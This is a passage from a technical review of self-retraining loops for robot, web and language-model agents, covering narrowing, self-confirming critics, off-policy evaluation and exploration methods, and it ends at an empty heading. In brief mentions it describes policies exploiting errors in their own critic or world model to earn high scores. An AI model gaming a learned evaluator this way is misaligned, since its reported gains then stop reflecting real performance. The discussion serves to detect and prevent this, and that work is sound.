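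Bai and colleagues report an average error of 2.8% for their phone judge, but they compare overall success rates, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected attempts can cancel out. Even if the judge misclassified only 2.8% of individual attempts, the attempts it accepted could still be poor training data on hard tasks, where the agent rarely succeeds. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the judge correctly accepts about 9.7% of all attempts and wrongly accepts about 2.5%, so about a fifth of the supposed successes are failures. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the share is about 2%.

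The problem is worse if the model supplies its own labels. Suppose it gives a particular wrong answer to a question half the time and the right answer 30% of the time. With enough attempts, a majority vote selects the wrong answer and the training rewards it. A program that checked attempts against the right answer would instead reward the 30% that were correct. Chen and colleagues describe an influential earlier study which found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and can make their answers worse by trying.

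R-Zero, a system for training models to reason, relies on such votes. One copy of a model writes questions, another answers them, and the most common answer counts as correct. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth.

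The training already penalized similar questions, but it compared only their wording, and only within the current batch. Many new questions repeated old ones in different words. By another model's count, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84%. R-Diverse compares the methods needed to solve the questions, checks new questions against all earlier rounds, and mixes some old questions back into training. With these changes, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6. Without the penalty based on earlier rounds and the replay of old questions, it ended at 49.6.

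R-Diverse still uses majority votes as labels, so at least over these five rounds, the lack of variety seems to have done more damage than the wrong labels. That may change over more rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in the fourth, and a clear decline began around the ninth. They argue that the late rounds mostly train the model on answers it is already confident in. Their decline came later than the one Li, He and colleagues saw, so the round at which R-Zero fails probably depends on the set-up and the test.

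Majority voting is harder to apply to phone agents. Two attempts can complete the same task through different actions, so there may be no single answer to count.

A reliable check on the answers prevents false successes but not narrowing. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models to solve programming problems, with an automatic grader marking each program right or wrong. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, even though the set of problems had not changed. Lin suspects that the model first strengthened useful habits, then concentrated on a few brittle patterns that had earned rewards.

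That was a single run, but the pattern recurred on a smaller scale when Lin trained the same model in ten consecutive stages of 20 steps. The success rate typically fell about 17 points from its peak by the end of a stage, both with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded answers more likely, and with GRPO. GRPO kept more of its gains from one stage to the next and finished at 20.7%, compared with 11.8% for REINFORCE. Stopping REINFORCE soon after the expected peak and continuing from the best version raised its final success rate to 22.2%. Penalties for changing the model too much did not prevent the collapse.

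Lin's models produced single answers and learned online, with the policy changing at every step. The speed of their collapse is therefore weak evidence of how fast a loop that retrains after hundreds of rollouts would collapse. But the result does show that perfect outcome labels don't make a loop safe to leave running.

### Loops that kept improving

Some retraining loops have improved agents a great deal with very simple methods. In *WebGym* (2026), a web agent trained only on its successes, using an online form of filtered cloning, raised its success rate on test tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. Separate runs started far apart but reached similar results after about 24,000 attempts. In several of the robot experiments, by contrast, filtered cloning soon stalled. The web agent probably did better partly because it kept updating as it collected data, so it learned from recent attempts at a wide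 range of tasks.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that operates computers, whose developers make several changes between training rounds. After each round, they look for tasks the agent still fails, obtain new demonstrations from stronger policies, and add new human recordings. For the reinforcement-learning stage, they have the agent try each task eight times and keep the task only if it succeeds at least once and fails at least once, which favors tasks of intermediate difficulty. A task with a 50% success rate passes this test 99% of the time, while one with a 5% or 95% success rate passes about a third of the time.

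The successful loops tend to focus training on tasks that are hard or new for the agent. WebRL created tasks from the agent's failures, DigiRL favoured successes on hard tasks, and R-Diverse kept looking for questions that needed new methods. Several also keep something from outside the latest batch, such as human demonstrations, old questions or the previous teacher's behaviour. The experiments don't show which of these features is essential, because the systems differ in too many other ways.

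Using a larger model does not reliably replace these precautions. R-Zero declined less with 8 billion parameters than with 4 billion, but OEL's decline on unfamiliar household tasks was much steeper with the larger model. The loops that improved were also run too briefly to rule out a later decline. ReSAIL ran for three rounds and R-Diverse for five, and R-Zero had also seemed to be working for its first three.

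## How can narrowing and self-confirmation be detected?

Narrowing and self-confirmation can occur even when the success rate is rising or the training loss is falling. In the earlier example, the robot stopped using grasp B after an unlucky first batch. Its critic rates grasp A, which the robot uses, accurately but still rates B too low. The latest batch contains no attempts with B, so the critic's average error on that batch is close to zero, and the recordings don't show the successes the robot is missing.

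The policy's own training loss can mislead too. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) notes that the average error over an episode may mostly reflect long movements through empty space, which rarely decide whether an attempt succeeds. A policy can match the recordings more closely on average while getting worse during the half-second when the gripper closes.

### Measures of narrowing

The simplest measure is the entropy of the policy's choices in one state:

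$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The exponential of the Shannon entropy, e^H, gives an effective number of options. Two grasps with equal shares give 2, a 90–10 split gives 1.4, and a 99–1 split gives 1.06.

Entropy is hard to compute for policies that output continuous movements, but engineers can sample many movements in the same situation and measure their spread. *FlowDPG* (2026) did this at 80 recorded states, drawing 50 short action sequences per state before and after reinforcement learning. Training narrowed the spread modestly on both robot tasks. Spread is an imperfect guide because a policy that jitters around one grasp can have a larger spread than a policy that switches cleanly between two similar grasps.

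*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures the recorded data instead. State–action coverage (SACo) compares the number of distinct state–action pairs, u, with the number in a reference dataset of the same size. Trajectory quality (TQ) places the average return, J, on a scale from a minimal policy at 0 to an expert at 1:

$$\text{SACo} = \frac{u}{u_{\text{ref}}} \qquad \text{TQ} = \frac{J - J_{\text{low}}}{J_{\text{high}} - J_{\text{low}}}$$

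Here J_low is the minimal policy's average return and J_high is the expert's.

In a retraining loop, the first batch is a natural reference. If it contains 4,000 distinct pairs and an equally large fifth batch contains 2,500, SACo has fallen to 0.63. For a robot, engineers must first divide positions and movements into cells, and SACo depends on the cell size.

Different algorithms need different data. Across 150 datasets from six simple simulated tasks, cloning needed high TQ, while Q-learning methods without any penalty for leaving the data needed high SACo. Methods that keep the policy close to the data did well with either. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applied offline learning to scheduling and found that coverage mattered more than quality. It also measured how densely the data covered the states that a good policy visits. Neither SACo nor TQ shows this, since an arm moving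 at random can cover many state–action pairs without going near the cup.

A count of distinct successful strategies is closer to what an engineer wants to know. Someone decides in advance which differences matter, such as whether the robot grasps the handle or the rim, or uses its left or right hand, and sorts the successes into those categories. Dong and colleagues' maps of gripper positions were a rougher version of this. Each batch should contribute the same number of successes, because 150 successes will usually reveal more strategies than 50 from the same policy.

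Narrowing can also open a gap between success on one try and success within several. If an agent succeeds at task i with probability p_i on each independent try, its average chance of at least one success in k tries over M tasks is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[1 - (1-p_i)^k\Big]$$

Suppose an agent starts with a 50% success rate on every task. After several rounds, it always succeeds on half the tasks but succeeds only 10% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate on one try has risen from 50% to 55%, but its success rate within eight tries has fallen from 99.6% to 78%. The eight-try rate measures how many tasks the agent can still do, but it doesn't measure how many ways the agent has of doing them, since an agent with a single strategy that works half the time would also score 99.6%.

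Some common measures of variety can miss a decline altogether. In the 15-round R-Zero experiment, where accuracy peaked in the fourth round, Wang and colleagues also tracked the policy's entropy, two measures of varied wording and the variance of the rewards. All four fluctuated without signalling the decline. A comparison of successive batches worked better. The researchers trained a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then compared how well it predicted that round and the next:

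$$C_t = \bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar\ell(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

Here ℓ̄ is the model's average prediction error, so a positive C_t means the new batch contains something the old one did not. C_t reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before a clear decline began. The researchers report the same pattern for five other methods.

A model fitted to an even mix of two grasps predicts a 90–10 mix equally well, so C_t is zero whether the loop is dropping a bad grasp or a good one.

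### Measures of self-confirmation

To check a critic, an engineer can compare its predictions with the results of fresh rollouts. Among attempts with a predicted success rate of 80%, about 80% should succeed. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) sorts attempts by what the agent expected and what happened:

| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent expected success | Confident success | Overconfident failure |
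| Agent expected failure | Underconfident success | Aware failure |

Underconfident successes are direct evidence that the critic underestimates some actions, but a policy that follows its critic seldom produces such successes because it avoids actions the critic scores low. A low count may mean that the critic is accurate, or that the robot never tried the actions the critic underestimates.

Higher predicted values don't prove that a policy has improved, either. In *FlowDPG*, the critic rated the trained policy's movements above the demonstrated ones. The researchers warn that such scores can't show whether the policy is really better or is exploiting the critic's errors, because it was trained to score well with that same critic.

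These checks must use rollouts that the critic has not trained on. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tried several checks on a real robot arm. Its loop used human corrections, and in later rounds a critic chose among the policy's proposed movements. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.

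Between 125,000 and 150,000 training updates, one critic's AUROC rose to 1.000 on its training data but fell on two sets of held-out attempts, from 0.943 to 0.897 and from 0.910 to 0.862. These drops were not visible in the training score, though they may have been chance because the margins of error overlapped.

A fuller check is to score every round's critic on held-out attempts from every round. The invented numbers below are the average predicted success rate minus the actual rate, in percentage points, for a loop that trains each critic only on the latest batch.

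| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | +1 | +9 | +14 |
| Critic 2 | −8 | 0 | +7 |
| Critic 3 | −21 | −9 | +1 |

Every critic looks accurate on its own batch. Critics 1 and 2 overestimate the value of what later policies did, and new data correct those errors. Critic 3 underestimates the value of what the robot used to do. The loop will not correct that error because the robot no longer behaves that way and so collects no new data on it.

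Comparisons with old batches need some care because critic 3 estimates what would happen if the current policy finished the attempt, whereas an older policy finished the attempts in batch 1. If the robot has improved since then, critic 3's estimates should be higher than the old results, which makes an estimate 21 points lower even more suspicious.

This table cannot show errors about actions that appear in no batch. To detect those, engineers often train several critics independently and treat disagreement as a warning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, tested this on one simulated puzzle task. At 128 recorded states, they blended the recorded action with a random one, in six steps from fully recorded to fully random. They made the agent start with the blended action and averaged the results of 64 rollouts.

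Two critics generally disagreed more when their prediction error was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.943 across six averages. One neighbouring pair of averages was out of order. This is good evidence that disagreement grows as actions move away from the data, but not that disagreement can identify a single misjudged action.

Critics can also agree and be wrong. Ten critics trained on the same 20 attempts with grasp B, of which 10 succeeded, will all estimate about 50%, even if their random starting weights differ, because they all learned from the same unlucky sample. Training each critic on a random resample of the attempts would give their estimates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which shows how uncertain an estimate from 20 attempts is. Resampling doesn't help with an action that nobody has tried, because every critic has to extrapolate, and networks of the same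 design may extrapolate in similar ways.

### Trying actions that the critic rejects

The decisive test is to make the robot take some of the actions that its critic rejects. Suppose the critic gives the rim grasp a 20% chance of success. An engineer makes the robot use that grasp 10 times, lets the policy carry on from there, and checks the outcomes without relying on the loop's own judge. With a true success rate p, the probability of at least five successes is

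$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{j=5}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{10-j}$$

The chance of five or more successes is 3% if the critic's estimate is correct and 62% if the true rate is 50%. Reaching five is therefore strong evidence against the estimate, but falling short does not confirm it, because the test misses a true rate of 50% in 38% of cases. With 20 trials and a threshold of eight successes, the false-alarm rate is still 3%, and the test detects a true rate of 50% in 87% of cases.

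Smaller errors take more trials to detect. If grasp B has a predicted success rate of 50% and a true rate of 70%, an engineer needs about 40 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing 30 rejected actions with 10 trials each produces about one false alarm on average, even if the critic is right about all of them, so surprising results are worth repeating.

Scoring rejected actions without carrying them out is a much weaker check. Ankile and colleagues had their critics score stored sets of proposed movements, but the robot never executed the alternatives, so every label was the outcome of the recorded attempt. A critic could improve its AUROC by telling easy situations from hard ones, even if it couldn't correctly rank the options within any one situation. *Robo-ValueRL* separately measures how well a critic tracks progress through a task and how well it ranks individual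 actions.

The test is easier in software, where researchers can return to exactly the same state. *MA-WAM* (2026) repeatedly restored a simulator and carried out all eight actions that a policy had proposed, to check the rankings of a world model rather than a critic. The model ordered pairs of actions correctly 58% to 74% of the time across five settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, did something similar with language-model agents that search for evidence. They returned to the moment before a decision, ran both the chosen action and an alternative, and let the same frozen agent finish each attempt. Replaying every decision would have cost too much, so they replayed a random selection and used the results to correct a predictor:

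$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}\,(D - d)$$

Here d is the predicted advantage of the chosen action over the alternative, and D is the difference the replay produced. The probability of replaying the decision is q, and S is 1 if the replay took place and 0 if not. Dividing by q makes the estimate right on average, as long as every decision has some chance of a replay. In an artificial task where the researchers could calculate the true answers, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. But single corrections are noisy, since at q = 0.05 a replay adds 20 times the observed error.

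### Estimating a policy's success from old recordings

Engineers can try to avoid new trials through *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would do from rollouts that other policies produced. Importance weighting gives a recorded attempt more weight if the new policy would have been more likely to act that way:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

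R_i is the return of attempt i. Suppose the old policy used grasp A in 900 of 1,000 attempts and B in the other 100, while the new policy would use B 90% of the time. Each attempt with B gets a weight of 9, and each attempt with A gets 1/9. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends checking the *effective sample size*:

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

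In this example, n_e is 123, so the 1,000 attempts provide roughly as much information as 123 attempts with the new policy. The weights multiply over an episode, so if each attempt involved three such choices, 1,000 attempts would provide about as much information as two with the new policy.

This happens with real data. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) evaluated a policy based on learned Q-values against 500 patient records. The effective sample size was 1.0, because one record carried almost all the weight. It cites an earlier study in which 2,531 intensive-care admissions had an effective sample size of 3.33.

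The weights are often impossible to calculate for robots. *RoboFQE* (2026) notes that robot datasets mix recordings from people, scripted controllers and earlier policies, so nobody knows how likely each recorded action was.

Even with known probabilities, importance weighting cannot measure how well an action works if the old policy never took it. If the recordings contain only grasp A and the new policy would use A and B equally, every recorded attempt gets a weight of 0.5. The estimated success rate is then half of A's 60%, or 30%. If B succeeds 70% of the time, the true rate is 65%, and the estimate omits the 35 points that B contributes. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, for one-step choices, the estimate falls short by exactly the expected reward from unrecorded actions. If the new policy used only B, the estimate would be zero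 however well B worked.

The average weight reveals the problem here, since it should be close to 1 and is only 0.5. The effective sample size does not, because it equals the full number of attempts when all the weights are equal. Recording more attempts with the old policy would not help. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about logs from deployed agents.

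*Fitted Q evaluation* estimates the value of one fixed policy by training a separate critic on the recordings instead of using the weights. However, the critic has to extrapolate to unrecorded actions. Ankile and colleagues compared its estimates for 16 of their earlier policies with the success rates they had measured on the robot. The rank correlation was 0.54 overall, but −0.37 among the six policies from their human-correction baseline. They used recorded data to spot critics that were getting worse and robot trials to measure performance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that off-policy evaluation can help engineers choose between policies but cannot validate behaviour that the recordings don't support.

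### Controls and numbers of trials

A study of value learning should also train plain cloning and filtered cloning on the same rollouts, with the same kind of policy network. Without those controls, a gain credited to the value function may actually come from the additional data.

Such controls can change how good a method looks. In simulation, Ankile and colleagues trained one policy with RECAP and another, on the same data, to imitate only the human-controlled parts of successful attempts. On the harder of two tasks, RECAP succeeded 65% of the time and the imitating policy 86%. On the easier task, their final success rates were 90% and 96%.

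They also came close to running the missing test of whether failures help a critic. They trained one critic on all the data and another only on human actions from successful attempts, then used each to choose among the same policy's proposals. The critic trained on all the data did 1.1 percentage points better on the easier task and 0.8 points better on the harder one, though the latter difference could be chance. The effect of the failures remains uncertain because neither critic clearly improved on the policy acting alone, and the restricted critic also lacked the robot's own successes.

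Policies should be tested from the same starting positions. In their robot trials, Ankile and colleagues drew 50 new positions each round, tested the competing methods in mixed order and hid from the operator which policy was running. This makes comparisons within a round fair, but an improvement between rounds could come from easier positions. Using the same positions every round avoids this, as long as nobody trains on them or uses them to choose between versions. Retesting the first policy every round would also reveal changes in the equipment, such as the oven mitt that bent out of shape.

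The number of trials depends mainly on how small a difference the study needs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% false-alarm rate, each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Distinguishing a 90% success rate from 93% takes about 1,350 trials per policy. Distinguishing 80% from 90% takes about 200, and 70% from 90% about 60. With the 50 trials per policy that several of the robot studies used, the success rate would have to fall from 90% to about 68% for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of trials needed if some positions are much harder than others.

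Detecting rare failures takes far more trials. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for a four-legged robot that fails about once in 2,800 rollouts, so observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 rollouts. The researchers instead test risky situations more often, while giving every situation some chance of selection, and use importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling. Here the weights are known because the researchers choose the test situations themselves.

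## How should data be collected so that errors get tested?

In every round, a retraining loop can test actions its critic rejects if the policy that collects the data sometimes takes them. But taking them leads to fewer successes, and a training method that stays close to its data may then copy them.

One example is the auto-bidding system that Li and colleagues described in 2024 and tested on Alibaba's advertising platform. The agent bids to win as much value as possible within each day's budget. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the best bid for an ad slot worth v is v/λ. Nobody knows λ in advance because it depends on all the day's auctions. The agent's action is to adjust λ every half hour, based on the time and the budget.

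In a simulation with 30 competing advertisers, repeated implicit Q-learning without exploration barely improved performance. Adding fresh random noise to every action helped at first, but performance then stalled well below that of an expert policy.

Li and colleagues traced the stall to pessimism. They collected datasets with different amounts of noise and trained a policy on each. Some noise improved the policy because the data covered more actions. Too much noise made the policy worse, because most recorded actions were then poor and offline training keeps the new policy close to them. The best amount of noise also depended on the training algorithm, so it is impractical to tune on a live system.

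### Noise that lasts all day

Their solution was to add the noise to the policy's parameters θ, the numbers inside the network, instead of to its actions:

$$\text{action noise: } a_t = \pi(s_t;\theta) + \varepsilon_t \qquad \text{parameter noise: } a_t = \pi(s_t;\theta+\varepsilon)$$

Action noise draws a new ε at every step. Parameter noise draws it once and keeps it for the whole day.

Suppose the current policy bids too low. Testing whether higher bids work better takes a full day of them, which action noise almost never produces. Over 48 steps, independent disturbances mostly cancel, and their average is typically only a seventh as large as a single one. The policy also offsets them, because a high bid leaves less budget than planned and it then bids lower to make the money last. A network with altered parameters can bid higher all day because the change also affects how it plans the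 budget.

Parameter noise gives each campaign its own altered network, so some campaigns do much better than the original network and others much worse. When Li and colleagues matched the average returns of parameter noise and action noise, parameter noise produced a wider spread, including very good days that almost never occurred with action noise. The drifting noise that Dong and colleagues used on robots falls between the two.

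Most days with parameter noise are still poor, so the training has to favour the good ones. Li and colleagues sample the steps of rollout i in proportion to a weight:

$$w_i \propto \exp(\hat{A}_i/\alpha), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{\bar{R}_i - \hat{V}(s_{i,0})}{\hat{V}(s_{i,0})}$$

The return R̄ uses predicted average rewards instead of actual rewards, so that a lucky day is not mistaken for a skilful one. V̂ is the expected return given the campaign's starting conditions, such as its budget. If a day was 10% better than expected, training with α = 0.1 samples it 2.7 times as often as an average day.

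The table shows the results after one simulated round.

| Noise during collection | Sampling in training | Average return | Change from starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter noise | Weighted | 591.5 | +7.5% |
| Parameter noise | Uniform | 461.7 | −16.1% |
| Action noise | Weighted | 552.1 | +0.3% |
| Action noise | Uniform | 554.0 | +0.7% |

Weighting hardly helps with action noise because action noise produces few outstanding days to favour. Without weighting, parameter noise does serious damage because the new policy imitates the many bad days. At the largest of the four budgets tested, though, action noise with uniform sampling scored slightly higher than parameter noise with weighting.

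The weights also affect the critic. A day 20% worse than expected counts about a seventh as much as an average day, so the critic still gets evidence about bad bidding, but much less of it.

### Falling back to a safe policy

Parameter noise can waste an advertiser's budget, so Li and colleagues added a rule that switches to a known safe policy when a day goes badly. The agent may take an exploratory action a_e only if

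$$\sum_{u<t} r_u + Q^{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_e) \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\,J_{\text{safe}}$$

The sum is what the campaign has earned so far. Q^safe is the expected further earnings if the agent takes the exploratory action now and follows the safe policy afterwards. J_safe is the safe policy's usual return, and ε is the acceptable loss. Suppose J_safe is 100 and ε is 5%, so the floor is 95. If the campaign has earned 60 and the expected further earnings are 38, the total is 98 and the agent explores. If the campaign has earned only 50, the total is 88 and the agent makes the safe bid.

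Li and colleagues state a theorem that the average return never falls below the floor, whatever the exploratory policy does. In their proof, the rule allows the last exploratory action of the day only if earnings so far plus expected earnings reach the floor, and the safe policy controls everything afterwards. The guarantee requires that the safe policy's critic not overestimate those expected earnings.

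However, the proof has a gap when outcomes are random, because whether an exploratory action is the last one depends partly on how well it went. Suppose the safe policy earns 50 in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, and the floor is 90. An exploratory morning earns 20 or 60 with equal probability, so the expected total is 40 + 50 = 90 and the rule allows it. After a morning of 60, the rule also allows an exploratory afternoon that earns 30, for a total of 90. After a morning of 20, the agent returns to the safe policy and ends with 70. The average total is therefore 80, which is below the floor.

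One fix is to count each exploratory action's expected loss, V^safe − Q^safe, toward a fixed daily limit. The exploratory morning would use up the whole limit of 10, and the average would be 90.

In the simulated tests, the original rule stayed within its limits. When the allowed loss was 40%, the actual loss was 20.2%. When the allowed loss was 20%, the actual loss was 3.9%. When it was 10% or less, the exploring agent did slightly better than the safe policy.

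The safety rule reduced how much the next policy improved, but less than simpler precautions did. After one round of training, the policy improved by 15.2% with no safety rule, 10.9% with this rule, 3.3% when every bid was kept within a fixed distance of the safe bid, and 2.3% with weaker noise. A fixed distance limit blocks good bids that are far from the safe bid as well as bad ones.

### Live results and later work

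In each round, 20,000 campaigns on the live platform collected data for one day. Li and colleagues then compared each new policy with a fixed one, trained by conservative Q-learning on older data, in a ten-day test on 1,500 campaigns.

| Round | Purchases (main measure) | Total sales | Cost per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.8% | +2.6% | −1.8% |
| 2 | +2.2% | +3.0% | −2.1% |
| 3 | +2.9% | +4.5% | −1.8% |
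| 4 | +3.6% | +3.4% | −2.6% |

The main measure rose in every round, which is rare evidence of a loop improving a commercial system. But Li and colleagues give no margins of error, and they ran no live loop without exploration. A policy trained on fresh data might have beaten one trained on old recordings even without exploration, so only the simulations show what exploration contributed.

*Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search* (2025) notes that only safe exploration policies may collect data on live advertising systems, and that many companies train entirely offline.

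Newer work suggests that the advantage of parameter noise depends on the type of policy. In *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model that plans a whole day of bidding. They started from mediocre data on a simulated benchmark. Plain retraining raised the score from 65.3 to 74.9, then to 77.5 and 77.8, while a model trained on the full dataset scored 102.0. Adding action noise in the first round gave almost the same score as adding parameter noise, about 82.

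Their explanation is geometric. Suppose a plan consists of D numbers and lies at distance d from the best plan. A deliberate change v, plus random noise of size σ in every number, alters the squared distance on average by

$$-2d\,v_{\text{toward}} + \|v\|^2 + D\sigma^2$$

Here v_toward is the part of the change that points toward the best plan. Only the first term moves the plan closer to the best one. The noise term grows with D because most random directions in a large space lead away from the best plan.

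Yao and colleagues therefore steer exploration. One model learns to reconstruct the current rollouts, and its error is large for unusual ones. It leaves out market conditions, which the agent cannot control. A second model generates rollouts that should be unusual and high in return. The score reached 103.4 after one round and 108.4 after three. Steering was also safer than adding noise. Only 0.1% of exploratory rollouts fell below the level of the worst tenth of ordinary ones, compared with 3.6% for parameter noise and 4.7% for action noise.

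### How much to explore, and which actions to try

A simple policy is to reserve a share of each batch for exploration. Yao and colleagues varied the share of exploratory rollouts in the training data. The score was about 103 when a third or just over half of the rollouts were exploratory, 101.6 when two thirds were, and 96.7 when all were. Ordinary rollouts are still needed because exploratory ones cover everyday situations less well.

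A much smaller share of rollouts can correct the critic's estimate of one underrated action, as in the earlier example where 5% went to grasp B. But an engineer seldom knows which action the critic has underrated. Uncertainty can help the engineer choose which actions to try.

*Optimism* adds a bonus for uncertainty where pessimism subtracts a penalty. In the example, grasps A and B began with 12 and 10 successes in 20 tries each, and the loop then used A 200 more times. With a bonus of √(1/n), where n is the number of tries, A now scores about 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67 and B scores 0.50 + 0.22 = 0.72, so the robot tries B. In a retraining loop, however, the scores stay fixed until the next training, so all 200 rollouts in the next batch would use B, even if B were terrible.

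To avoid relying on one critic that may be wrong, the engineer trains several, each on a random resample of the recorded attempts, and picks one at random to guide each rollout. After the same 200 rollouts with A, about a fifth of these critics would still rate B higher, so the next batch would include about 40 attempts with B. B's share would then rise or fall with the results.

Robots choose among endless possible movements, so they first need a shortlist. Luo, Sun and Song (2026), in *DF-ExpEnse*, sample candidate actions from a diffusion policy and choose the one with the highest

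$$\min_k Q_k(s,a) + \alpha\,\mathrm{std}_k\,Q_k(s,a)$$

The first term is the critics' lowest estimate, and the second measures how much their estimates differ. If two critics give one action 0.60 and 0.62, and another 0.50 and 0.80, the robot takes the second action at α = 1 and the first at α = 0. On simulated walking and manipulation tasks, robots that chose actions this way learned from fewer steps than robots that always took the action with the highest estimate.

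Luo and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning can make the proposals so similar that there is nothing left to choose between, so they take some candidates from the original policy. Their agents learned online, so critics could correct a poor choice sooner than in a loop with large batches.

### Keeping exploration plausible

Random movements can damage a robot, and most of them teach it little. *SOE* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) restricts exploration to variations that resemble useful actions. The system compresses each observation into a short code that keeps what matters for choosing an action. To explore, it varies the code at random and turns the result into a movement. The variation might shift a reach to the left or curve it, but it should not make the arm shake. The ordinary policy runs on a separate path, so training the exploration module does not degrade the policy.

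On a real mug-hanging task, a policy that practised without added exploration saw its success rate fall from 47% to 38% after training on its own data, while with SOE the rate rose to 56%. On a lamp-assembly task, success rose from 50% to 56% without exploration and to 69% with SOE. An older method that added random noise to the policy's internal signals reached 50% on both tasks and made the movements much jerkier.

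These rates match whole numbers of successes out of 32, so SOE's gains amount to three and six extra successes. The simulated evidence is firmer, with 400 tests per result. Over several rounds, SOE was the only method to improve consistently on all four tasks.

Under this restriction, SOE can vary a familiar grasp but is unlikely to discover one that nobody has recorded, because the code learns from recorded actions.

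### Deliberate mistakes and human help

A good policy records few recoveries, so in *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) cause errors deliberately. In simulation, they make the gripper slip, close early or miss its target, and a planning program then completes the task. On real robots, people set up the error and steer the robot through the recovery.

When the researchers simply added recordings like these to the training data for towel folding, success fell from 40% to 0% because the policy imitated the mistakes along with the recoveries. They therefore train first on the recoveries alone, then on whole recordings with value labels of 1 for a recovery and 0 for the actions that caused the trouble. With four times the original amount of recovery data, the policy folded the towel in 70% of tests with these labels and 20% without them.

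The headline result, a rise from 20% to 75% in tests where a person disturbed the robot, covers only two tasks with ten tests each and uses the larger dataset. With the original 50 recoveries per task, the average over four tasks rose only from 20% to 30%. Deliberate mistakes also cover only the kinds of trouble someone anticipated, and a planner's recovery does not show whether the robot's own rejected action would have worked.

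Human operators who watch the robot and take over can find more realistic problems, but their interventions distort the recorded outcomes. Suppose a bad grip succeeds 30% of the time when the robot works alone, and an operator rescues 90% of the other attempts. The recordings then show 93% success, and a critic trained on them will treat the bad grip as nearly harmless. If the operator instead takes over whenever the robot tries the rim grasp, the data never show whether that grasp works.

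Ankile and colleagues run 50 rollouts without help in each round, because assisted results reveal little about how the robot performs alone. With help, person and robot together completed the task 98% of the time. The unassisted failures determine some of the starting positions for the next batch, and the rest are the positions farthest from any already tried. For one policy with an 86% success rate, 95% of failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so evenly spread practice would mostly repeat what the robot could already do.

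They also noticed that a correction teaches only recovery. If the robot drops an object, the operator shows it how to pick the object up, but not how to carry it safely. So after a serious mistake, the operator resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task from the same starting point. With a critic choosing among proposed actions, this system beat ordinary human correction by 10 to 34 percentage points on three real tasks.

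### Testing actions in imagination

A learned world model lets an agent try risky actions without carrying them out. In *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the policy proposes a short sequence of movements, a video model predicts what the cameras would see, and a value model scores the predicted images. The advantage is the average predicted value minus the value of the current scene. The policy then trains on the proposed movements, labeled with that advantage.

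On three real tasks, RISE succeeded in 85%, 85% and 95% of tests, compared with 50%, 40% and 60% for RECAP trained on the same recorded data. RISE's first stage closely follows RECAP, so much of the difference probably comes from the imagined practice.

Real data still mattered. In a brick-sorting test, the success rate was 50% when recorded data made up 60% of the training mix and 5% when it made up 10%. The value model also needed failure data. Removing the part of its training that used failed rollouts and bootstrapping cut success from 70% to 35%.

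The policy may learn to exploit errors in the world model, as agents did in the tandem experiments with world models. If the video model wrongly shows a cup staying upright after a shove, shoving gets a high advantage and the policy learns to do it. Yang and colleagues limit the problem by starting from recorded scenes and chaining at most two predictions, because errors build up. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses several models and measures their disagreement at every imagined step, which helps flag where the rollout has gone beyond the data.

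Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model can predict physically impossible events in rare situations. Actions that the policy avoids are rare in the data, so the model is least reliable where retraining confirms the policy's errors. The model can help choose which avoided actions to try, but the robot still has to try them physically.

### How few rounds can be enough?

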